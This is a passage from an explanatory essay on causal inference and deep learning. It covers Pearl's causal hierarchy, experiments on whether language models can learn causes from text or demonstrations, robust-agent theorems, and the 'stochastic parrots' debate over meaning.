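Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the coins are a typical case. For a given model, a level *collapses* into the one below it if every model of the same variables that matches the given model on the lower level also matches it on the higher one. A researcher could then get the higher-level answers from any model that fits the lower-level facts. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost all structural causal models, no level collapses.

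"Almost all" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one in which a level collapses. Such models still exist, just as 0.5 is a possible value for a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, even though the probability of drawing exactly 0.5 is zero. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always equals X, anyone who knows the results of every experiment on the model can work out every counterfactual. The theorem doesn't establish how common such exceptions are in the real world, because real mechanisms need not be drawn at random.

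Pearl's argument about observation and action does not need this qualification, because observations alone never determine all the effects of actions. If the observed variables are correlated, a model with a hidden common cause can always explain the correlation without any of them affecting another. If they are uncorrelated, a model can still fit the data and include an effect that the data don't show. Suppose that half of all patients take a drug, and that half of those who take it and half of those who don't recover. These figures show no correlation between taking the drug and recovering, but they fit a model in which the drug would cure a quarter of all patients, none of whom take it. In that model, giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters.

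### Why a larger network does not help

Large networks can approximate almost any function, but a large enough network will not necessarily find the right causal model. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model, in which a separate neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. The paper proves that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers on all three levels. Networks can therefore represent causal knowledge. But the hierarchy theorem also holds for neural causal models, so matching the observed data does not guarantee correct predictions about the effects of actions.

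The coin example shows how both results can be true. A network can reproduce model A with one setting of its parameters and model B with another. Both settings have the same loss on observed data, so only the network's inductive bias can favour one of them. A larger network has more settings that match the data, but no more information for choosing among them.

Ordinary image classifiers can have the same problem. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the researchers changed a single digit, however, the networks' answers disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of cases, the same rate at which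 labels based on colour would disagree with labels based on shape.

### A hidden wiring diagram

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measured how much causal information can be missing from observed data. One of Emadi's families of models works like a control panel. A master switch is on or off at random, and ten relays copy it. Wires connect each of ten lamps to some of the relays, and a lamp lights up only if the master switch and all of its own relays are on. Each of the 100 possible wires may be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible wiring diagrams, or about 10³⁰. (Emadi's proofs cover any number of relays and lamps.)

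Someone who only watches the panel sees everything on half the time and everything off the other half, whatever the wiring. Emadi proves that the *mutual information* between the wiring and the data, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other, is zero for a sample of any size. If all the wiring diagrams are equally likely, a learner with only these data has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of correctly predicting the effects of every action.

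A learner that sees only associations has to guess at even a single prediction. Suppose someone forces one relay off and asks how likely a particular lamp is to be off. The correct answer is 1 if a wire connects them and 1/2 if not. Such a learner can't get its average error below 1/4, the same error it would get by answering 3/4 every time. An experimenter can quickly find all 100 connections by forcing each of the ten relays off in turn and repeating each trial until it is clear which lamps always stay dark.

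Real systems rarely have parts that always move together, and Emadi shows that less extreme cases can be much easier. If every combination of values sometimes occurs and the random influences on different variables are independent, anyone who knows which variables directly affect which others can calculate the effect of every action from observed data. Without that knowledge, much uncertainty can remain. The control panel example proves that some data sets, however large, contain no information about causes, but it doesn't prove that most real data sets are like this.

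### What causal assumptions add

Bareinboim and colleagues use the example of a drug to show how an assumption can make up for missing information. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Almost all of these patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and seldom to anyone else. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The survival rates below follow from the probabilities in their model.

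| Group | Share of patients | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| All patients in the records | 100% | 74% | 32% |
| If everyone were treated alike | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The drug looks very effective in the records because doctors give it mainly to people who were likely to survive anyway. Giving it to everyone would reduce survival from 40% to 25%.

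A researcher who has never heard of the resistance can still discover this. Suppose the researcher knows that doctors decide by blood pressure and otherwise at random. Within each blood-pressure group, treated and untreated patients are then alike on average, so the researcher can compare them and weight each group by its share of all patients:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here z stands for a blood-pressure group. For treated patients the sum is 1.000 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25, and for untreated patients it is 0.40. Both match the true effects, and the calculation uses only one thing from the second level, the assumption about how doctors decide.

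The result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that doctors had handed out the drug at random and that high blood pressure was a side effect. The records could have been the same, but the drug would really have raised survival from 32% to 74%. Pearl notes that when a causal diagram links every pair of variables, as the diagrams for both of these scenarios do, the data can neither confirm nor refute the diagram.

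In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) worked out exactly which causal questions can be answered by combining a causal diagram with data from lower levels of the causal hierarchy. Researchers call this *identification* and distinguish it from *estimation*, which is estimating the answer from data once they have a formula for it. Pearl (2022) said in an interview that machine learning excels at estimation but is almost helpless at identification.

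Xia and colleagues show that networks can in principle do both, if someone supplies the diagram. Their method trains two copies of a neural causal model to match the same data. One copy is also trained to make the effect as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible. If both copies give the same value, the diagram and the data determine the effect. For the coins, both copies would give 0.9 if the diagram had a single arrow from X to Y. If the diagram also allowed a hidden common cause, perfectly trained copies would give 0.95 and 0.45. This range is 0.5 wide because X was 0 in half of the cases, and the data don't show what Y would have been in those cases under X = 1.

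A learner doesn't always need a complete diagram. Emadi cites a result showing that observed data alone can be enough to tell causes from effects when the variables affect one another linearly and without loops, and the random influences on them are independent and don't follow a bell curve. A network's inductive bias could also make up for an incomplete diagram if it happened to favour the kind of mechanism that produced the data. A network that preferred model A would be right about the coins whenever A was true, but it could never tell from its observed data whether A was true.

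### Which learners does the theorem limit?

The causal hierarchy theorem is not specific to neural networks. A statistician who has only the table of coin frequencies faces the same limit as a network, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that more computing time or memory would not help. The need for assumptions also does not come from Pearl's notation. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), which compares three frameworks for the subject, begins from the same requirement.

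The theorem does not limit curve fitting as such either. The straight line through the pressure readings from the sealed pot came from ordinary least squares, but it predicts how the pressure will change if someone heats the pot, because the experimenter set the temperatures. The same procedure applied to passively collected readings might have found only an association.

Pearl's own claim allows for this. Xia and colleagues quote *The Book of Why*, which Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie, as saying that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data" and lack a causal model. People who shorten this to "neural networks cannot learn causes" leave out both conditions. A network trained only on hospital records probably meets them, but a program that learns by acting does not. In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, Pearl also drew a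 distinction between learning from records of events and learning from texts about causes.

In the Quanta interview, Pearl expected people to program causal models into machines at first, and machines later to propose their own and test them against data. Pearl's *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021) describes an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, about how machine learning and causal inference fit together. One possibility they discussed was that causal reasoning is a special kind of inductive bias within machine learning. Pearl prefers to treat machine learning as a supplement to causal inference. Bengio helped prove, with Xia, that networks need structural assumptions to predict the effects of actions from observed data, so Pearl and Bengio agree that such data are not enough by themselves.

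### Where a simulation gets its causes

Tuned simulations also use observed data, but they start above the first level. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues explain in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that a physical model usually consists of differential equations, which give the rate of change of each quantity in terms of the current values of the others. If the equations describe the real mechanisms, a scientist can read the causes from them and calculate the effects of changing one quantity. A person usually has to devise such equations, whereas a statistical model can often learn from observations alone.

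Climate scientists rely on causal assumptions when they ask how much people contributed to a heatwave or a flood. *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events* discusses a method that uses simulated experiments to find how likely an event is in the actual world and in a world where a chosen cause is different. The second probability is justified by equations that the modelers assumed before they tuned the model. Fitting the model to weather records would not be enough by itself.

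It is hard to call a network just another tuned simulation and also cite Pearl against it. If Pearl is right, a simulation with sound equations can answer questions about actions that a network fitted only to passive data cannot, so the two differ in kind.

However, Schölkopf and colleagues warn that equations may describe how a system changes over time without capturing its mechanisms, and may then give wrong answers about interventions. The approximations in climate models could have this fault. When the Max Planck team changed how its model simulated clouds, the warming that the model predicted from a doubling of carbon dioxide fell by more than half. The physical equations allowed the team to predict the effect of the doubling, but the amount of warming predicted depended heavily on the parts that the team had tuned.

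## Can text, experiments or goals supply the missing causal knowledge?

Pearl's argument applies to learners whose data contain only associations. Language models learn from text, which is full of claims about causes, reports of experiments and guesses about what might have happened. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, Pearl had to decide whether his argument still applied to such systems.

### How Pearl revised the argument

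Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the new programs had made him reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. He had not allowed for training text that contained causal information, which a program could cite without observing the events. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" for such systems, because text may include information from the ladder's second and third levels.

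In the two-coin example, no number of tosses can distinguish model A from model B, but one sentence from the person who built the apparatus, such as "Y copies X", can. A learner that reads this sentence gets the answer from someone who already knew the mechanism, rather than inferring a cause from a correlation.

Pearl tested ChatGPT on a story from *The Book of Why* in which a captain signals, two soldiers fire, and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first remarked on the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it gave what Pearl called an A+ answer, that the second soldier would have fired on the same signal and the prisoner would still be dead. Pearl thought that a network trained on records of real firing squads could not even have understood the question. But he denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and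 he predicted that a user would have to prompt it from scratch again for a problem with the same structure about inoculations.

By 2026 Pearl was saying that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because their input already includes information from higher levels (*Turing Award Winner*, an interview in The Peterman Post). In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), an episode of Making Sense with Sam Harris, he said that they summarise world models written by people and do not discover those models from data. For example, what they learn about a treatment comes from doctors who have already interpreted the hospital records.

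The statements of 2023 and 2026 are consistent about the mathematics. The theorem still holds, but a system that reads about causes doesn't meet its conditions. Pearl's remaining objection is about who worked out the causes. As a test, he proposes giving a system raw records of patients, smoking and cancer, letting it choose some experiments, and seeing whether it can do a scientist's job without articles from the internet. He thinks current language models would fail.

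No human scientist works under that restriction, and Pearl himself told Mackenzie that people learn a lot about causes from books. He replies that a baby who has read nothing still finds out which of its toys make a noise. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether language models could do something similar, and whether they can use what they have read in situations that no author described.

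### Reciting causes and working them out

Zečević and others argued in 2023 that text cannot supply the missing causal knowledge, and called language models "causal parrots". *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) summarises their argument that the models recite correlations among causal facts in their training data and perform no inference. On this view, a model links "smoking" to "causes cancer" in the same way that it links "the cat is on the" to "mat". Willig and others went further, writing that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess" (quoted in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

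The first claim could be true even if the second is false. A student might learn from a book that doctors prescribe a drug according to blood pressure, and then use that fact in a calculation that isn't in any book. To find out whether a model can do this, researchers need problems whose answers could not have been in its training data.

The benchmark Corr2Cause consists of such problems. Each one lists which of several unnamed variables correlate, and which stop correlating once others are held fixed. The model then has to judge whether a causal statement must be true, meaning that it holds in every causal diagram that fits the list. The answer follows logically from the text, so Pearl's theorem does not prevent a model from finding it. GPT-4 still scored only 29.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false positives. A much smaller model, LLaMA-7B, scored 92.0 after training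 on about 206,000 similar problems. However, models trained in this way did far worse when researchers changed only the variables' names, as one would expect if the models had learned patterns in the wording rather than how to reason about causes.

Roy and Parbhoo argue that such failures are unavoidable. They treat the model as giving a score to each candidate answer, and prove that the scores of two similar candidates can differ by at most

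Bκ√(2δ)

Here δ measures how far apart the model's representations of the two candidates are, κ limits the size of those representations, and B limits the weights that turn them into scores. If Bκ is 1 and δ is 0.02, the largest possible gap is 0.2. If δ falls to 0.0002, the maximum falls to 0.02. In problems with more variables, the few words that decide the answer make up a smaller part of the text. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, until the model cannot reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.

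This result applies only to the *lazy regime*, in which training changes the parameters so little that the network's measure of similarity stays almost fixed. The kernel in Domingos's theorem, by contrast, could change throughout training. A network that learns a new representation, in which the deciding words count for more, has left the lazy regime, so the limit no longer applies to it. Roy and Parbhoo call the limit intrinsic to these ways of training, but they have proved it only for the lazy regime.

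Their experiments have a weakness too. They extended Corr2Cause to problems with 7 to 24 variables and trained the model RoBERTa-Large on 1.3 million of them. Its accuracy fell from 69.7% on the smallest problems to 35.1% on the largest. But the correct answer to every problem in the extended set is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%.

Roy and Parbhoo tested a remedy in which an outside program keeps a list of possible causal diagrams with a probability for each. The program sends small questions to an unmodified language model, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another, and updates the probabilities after each answer. On the original benchmark, this raised GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2. The procedure adds no experimental data, because nobody sets any real variable. The gain came from dividing the problem into steps and keeping track of the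 results outside the model. A low score on the undivided problem is therefore poor evidence that a model has only memorised causal phrases.

### Missing numbers

Text may also leave gaps on the first level of the ladder, where Pearl thinks learning from data works best. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know how common things are in the United States, using ten sources such as the census bureau's yearly survey and federal health surveys. One question was how likely a 16-year-old is to have ever used marijuana. On their scale, an uninformed guess scores 0, and a score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey.

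The best open models averaged 41 on questions that involved one characteristic of a person, such as age, and 33 on questions that combined several. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder questions, but still did poorly. Someone who answered each of those questions with the national average for every group of people would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues say that with this as the zero point, all the models would have scored close to zero. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where it had scored nothing.

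Such numbers matter for causal questions. In the drug and blood pressure example, weighting each group by its share of all patients showed that the drug would cut survival from 40% to 25%. Suppose a language model used the correct causal diagram and the correct survival rates for each group, but assumed that 50% of all patients had high blood pressure when the true share was 23.75%. The same formula would then give 51% survival with the drug and 50% without it, so the harmful drug would look harmless.

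Plečko and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of interventions and counterfactuals must be limited too. The theorem they cite supports only the weaker claim that a model with the wrong frequencies is not guaranteed to get the effects of actions right. Its training text may still include the result of a randomised trial, which gives the effect directly. The models they tested are also well behind the best of late 2026.

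### Learning to experiment by imitation

Pearl's test for an automated scientist includes running experiments, and some programs learn by acting. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. Pearl told Mackenzie that this puts the program at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move wins more often than another. According to Pearl, without a causal model it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has never tried, or work out the combined effect of two actions from the effect of each.

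Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to experiment without acting during training, as a person might from a textbook. Their simplest task had five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every round. The player had five turns to set variables and see how the others changed, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible. The researchers wrote an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out the connections and chose the best action. They trained a network only to predict the expert's next action from recordings, as a language model is trained to predict the next token.

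In the training rounds, D never affected E, either directly or through other variables. In the test rounds, E depended mainly on D. The network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so its design included no assumption that a connection from D to E would work like any other. The network still found the connection through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than four simpler rules did. One of these rules repeated whichever action had produced the highest target value so far, and two others relied on correlations. A follow-up experiment confirmed that the network had to intervene during the test rather than only observe.

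A network trained on a ten-variable version also learned to choose its experiments. A cue marked the five variables that mattered in each round. Given five it had never seen together, the network tested each one once and none of the others.

This does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, since the recordings showed an expert intervening and what happened next. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, the data in a scientific paper do not become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. The result does contradict the inference that a passively trained network can only recite its training data, because those data contained no connection from D to E for it to recite.

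Lampinen and colleagues then gave a similar problem to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The objects in a scene differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The model could alter an object to make it the odd one out in some respect, then see whether choosing it earned a reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the secret feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could still solve new cases in which the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

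Explanations could even make up for data that left the cause undetermined. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the networks could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some networks also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later separated the features, these networks chose the object with the unique shape.

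These were small worlds with no feedback loops and few possible experiments, and an expert had shown the networks how to investigate them. The results fall well short of Pearl's automated scientist, but they show that a system can learn a method for finding causes by predicting what someone else will do, and then find a cause that was absent from its training.

### More experimental data in training

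In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small language models on records from artificial worlds to test whether including more records of experiments helps more. In the test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden common cause made the two negatively correlated, so a model that copied the correlation would get the direction of the effect wrong. In one of these worlds, the correlation was −0.86, while an experiment gave an effect of +0.53.

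Xun tested six shares of experimental examples in the training data, from none to all. The models were then given observational records from a new world and had to predict what would happen to Y if someone set X. As the share of experiments rose, they got the direction right in 50%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40% of the worlds. Xun attributes the first figure to luck. The size of the predicted effect grew steadily with the share of experiments, but its direction continued to follow the correlation. Following the correlation was reasonable, since it matched the direction of the effect for most pairs of variables in training. The few observational records contained no sign that a hidden cause had reversed the correlation, as expected from the hierarchy theorem.

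The kind of evidence in the prompt made a much bigger difference. Xun compared three models that had the same training recipe but read different kinds of records, both in training and in the test. The table shows their results in 50 worlds.

| Records from the world | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
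| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Xun then took the model that had learned from both observational and experimental records and deleted the observational ones from its prompts. It now got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. Doubling the number of experimental records while keeping the observational ones had not helped. The model had learned to use experiments, but its answers followed the correlations when the prompt contained both kinds of record.

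Its success with experiments did not extend to negative effects. Every effect in the training worlds had been positive, and on textbook problems the models trained on experimental records predicted a positive effect in 96.3% of the cases where the effect was negative. After retraining with effects of both signs, the model that read only experiments no longer made this error in worlds like those it had trained on, but it still did on the textbook problems. Someone who regards networks as fitted functions would expect them to mistake a regularity in the training data for a fact about the world in this way.

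Most of Xun's models had about 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With 930 million, the model given both kinds of record still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the one given only experiments. These figures may not hold for a large model trained on ordinary text. But together with the follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, the experiment suggests that models mainly learn a method from past experiments. The facts about a new system still have to come from experiments on that system, or from someone who knows it.

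### What a robust agent must know

An agent with a goal might have a reason to learn causes even if nobody tries to teach it any. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which keeps choosing well through enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The proof holds however the agent is designed or trained.

The coins show why. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1 without seeing either coin. Someone tells it that they will set Y to 0 with probability q, and will otherwise set X to 1. In model A, the probability that Y is 1 is then 0.9(1 − q), so 1 is the better bet when q is below 4/9, and 0 is better when q is above 4/9. In model B, the probability is 0.5(1 − q), so 0 is the better bet whenever q is above zero. If q is 0.2, a good agent bets on 1 in model A and on 0 in model B.

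An observer who sees only the agent's bets can work out the causal fact behind them. If the agent switches its bet at q = 4/9, the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1 must be 1/(2 × 5/9), or 0.9. Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of variables. For almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, a perfect agent's choices under all such changes determine the complete causal diagram of everything that affects its reward, along with all the probabilities. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for choosing well under such changes.

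Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does to the body, but cannot make random decisions to see who recovers. To keep judging correctly which patients are at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical program would need the same knowledge to do this.

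The conditions are demanding, because the agent must do well under every *local* change to every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, and under every random mixture of such changes. A local change sets a variable to a fixed value or alters it by a rule that ignores the other variables. There are infinitely many mixtures, so no finite series of tests could confirm that a real network meets this condition. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model. They also assume that the agent's decision does not alter the environment that determines its reward. That assumption holds for a program that classifies pictures but not for a robot that moves boxes, although they expect the result to extend to cases like the robot's.

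Another assumption is that the agent knows which change has taken place. This is less restrictive than it looks, because being told only makes the task easier. Whatever else the agent needs to know, it would also need to know if it weren't told.

In the theorem, saying that an agent has "learned a causal model" means that anyone who knew how it would choose under every change could calculate the effects of interventions from those choices. This doesn't establish whether the network stores a causal diagram or reasons with one.

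The theorem supports neither side of the dispute about deep learning until someone establishes how robust a particular network is. Ordinary test scores cannot establish this, as Khanzadeh and colleagues showed with coloured digits. If a network kept working through every such change, its critics could no longer say that it had learned only associations.

A goal also cannot provide information that the training data lack. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier trained on any number of feature-label pairs, where the labels cause the features. To adapt to changes in the features or the labels, the classifier must know which causes which, and the pairs alone do not generally determine this, however strong the incentive to find out. Unlabelled examples collected after a change can help. If the features change when someone alters how often each label occurs, the labels must affect the features.

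## Are language models stochastic parrots?

The sentence "Y copies X" can tell a reader which coin depends on which, but only if the reader connects the words to the coins. Some linguists deny that a language model can do this. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018 over whether anyone could learn the meaning of a language from its form alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the negative answer its best-known defence. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

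Their argument led to the phrase "stochastic parrot", which people now use for two different claims: that a model's words mean nothing, and that a model only rearranges text it has stored.

### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller define form as whatever an observer can record of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or a signer's hand movements. They define meaning as a relation between a form and something outside language, written as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose for which someone uses it. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a real window.

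Another relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. A listener starts from this meaning and uses the situation to work out the speaker's intent. If a photographer asks a man to "do a Napoleon", the man needs to know more than who Napoleon was to realise that he should put a hand inside his coat.

Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of characters or words. Its training data contain many expressions but no intents or conventional meanings, so they conclude that it cannot learn how expressions relate to either. The argument resembles Pearl's in that different pairings of words with things could in principle be consistent with the same text, just as two causal models could produce the same coin tosses.

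### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, listens in on the underwater cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics. In time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types, though it still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

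One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O probably passes as B as long as A chats about daily life, because small talk mostly has a social function and the replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O can't build it, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O says that too. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes a person is replying and reads meaning into the words.

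Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about, and she would discover its deception if she survived. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its output was "You're not going to get away with this!"

Chatbots today give usable advice about bears. That doesn't prove they understand it, because a language model was trained on wilderness guides and might be repeating one, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. But it does weaken Bender and Koller's argument. Their prediction that the octopus would fail needed a further premise, that useful answers about the real world require a mapping from words to things. That premise looks too strong, at least for subjects that people have written a lot about. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Hunting undead stochastic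 parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller also thought no pure language model could complete the sentence "Three plus five equals".

Another of their examples replaces English with the programming language Java, and takes the meaning of a program to be the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. A model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, would have no access to the programs as they run. But real collections of code give a model more information than this, because they include tests that list an input next to the output it should produce, and comments that explain what each part does. Pearl had to concede something similar about text that describes causes. People write down a good deal about the world outside language, and a model trained on their writing receives that information too.

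### The 2021 paper

Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") built on this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), but their paper is mostly about the risks of very large language models. They object to the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text from the web, and data sets too large for anyone to document.

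The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about why readers find a language model's output convincing. The passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". *Stochastic* means involving chance. *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives the example of a poker hand. Nobody can predict the hand, but the hands dealt over many games follow a known distribution. A chatbot's next token is similar, because the program usually draws it at random from the probabilities it has predicted.

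Bender and colleagues say that text from a language model has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. It seems coherent because readers imagine an author and what that author meant, as they do with any text. The danger is that readers trust fluent text when they shouldn't. In one case they describe, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

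They also considered models inside larger systems that steer the output towards a style or topic. In a footnote, they distinguished such steering from communicative intent and suggested asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

### What the authors say now

Two of the authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Mitchell's *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, published in March, limits it to language models and, according to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, makes clear that whole "AI systems" do not count. She also defends the phrase as a guard against treating models as people, since fluent language leads readers to assume an intelligence like their own. The discussion below the essay quotes one of the 2021 authors as saying that the models are not designed for verbatim playback, but parrot "smaller spans of text" that are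 likely to follow what came before.

Bender contributed *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. In a separate article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" does not pick out any coherent set of technologies. If so, it makes sense to ask whether a particular system is a parrot, but not whether "AI" in general is one.

Both restrictions matter because many current systems are trained further on people's ratings, or on whether their answers are correct, so they are no longer language models in Bender and Koller's original sense. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase described models that had only learned to predict text, and that today's chatbots are nothing like them.

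Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the 2021 passage sentence by sentence and defends much of it. For example, a model may have access to live data about whether a train has left, but the data reach it as more text. He has most trouble with the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader, because an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. He also thinks the training data include people sharing thoughts with a listener, at least on the surface, but leave out the intent. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, he stops using the parrot to describe systems in which several agents work together.

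### Two claims under one name

*Hunting undead stochastic parrots* counts at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot", and objects that critics who lose the argument over one can move to another without admitting it. The distinction between the claim about meaning and the claim about recombination is the important one for deciding whether deep learning is only curve fitting.

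A pocket calculator has no intentions and means nothing by "221", but it correctly works out 13 × 17 without looking up an old sum. A tourist who reads "Where is the station?" aloud from a phrasebook means the question, even though the sentence is stored text.

A machine that stores only the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 will fail on 13 × 17. We can predict this from knowing what it stores, but not from knowing that it means nothing by its digits, because that is also true of the calculator, which gets the answer right. So the claim about meaning doesn't help us predict where a model will fail, unless we add a premise like the one about the bear. We can predict failures from the claim about recombination, because a model that only rearranges stored text should do badly when the right answer differs from everything similar in its training data.

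If a language model only recombines stored text, how much that limits it depends on the size of the pieces. If they are single words, every novelist does the same. If they are longer, there are soon too many for a model to have seen them all. Before neural networks, engineers used *n-gram* models, which predict each word from the few words before it by counting what followed them in earlier text. Bender and colleagues mention one for English that contained 1.8 trillion sequences, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. Most of these are nonsense, but enough of them make sense that a model constantly encounters sequences it has never seen. It has to treat some different sequences as alike, and whether that amounts to more than recombination depends on which ones.

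Bender has sometimes made a claim about performance as well as meaning. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes her as telling a Harvey Mudd College audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. The comparison is wrong if it means that the answers are unrelated to the questions, since models often score far above chance on tests. She may have meant only that plain text prediction doesn't aim at truth. That weaker claim is reasonable, but it doesn't fit models that developers have also trained to give correct answers.

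### Can words have meaning without seeing or touching?

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the claim about meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. Someone who has never seen a coconut may know that it grows on a palm, has a hard shell and is heavy enough to hurt, and so could give good advice about firing one from a catapult. Words such as "unicorn" have meaning although they refer to nothing. On this account, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to settle whether it has meanings, because its training data and loss can't settle the question.

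Bender and Koller answer this with an argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A person who knows no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A web of concepts may likewise need some connection to the world.

In their survey, Millière and Buckner use an older distinction between two parts of knowing a word. Inferential competence connects words with other words, as in knowing that a coconut is a fruit. Referential competence connects words with things, as in picking out the coconut on a table. The octopus has no referential competence, but it could have a lot of inferential competence. Most of what people ask a chatbot for is text, so inferential competence may let a chatbot do much of what they ask.

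Another reply is that language models have indirect contact with the world. In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière (2024) describes an argument he made with Mollo that a model's internal states can acquire the function of tracking things in the world, and so can be correct or incorrect. Similarly, a fuel gauge sits outside the tank, but its function is to indicate the fuel level, so it is wrong if it reads "full" when the tank is empty.

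None of this gives a model communicative intent or makes it accountable for what it writes. If meaning requires either, the claim that a model's words lack meaning may well be true, and better performance could not refute it. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* accepts the claim if meaning requires accountability, but points out that the claim is then about the model's social standing and leaves open how well the model can reason. Accountability is important to anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's advice, but a company could take full legal responsibility for its model's mistakes without changing any of the model's answers.

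### Changing a familiar test

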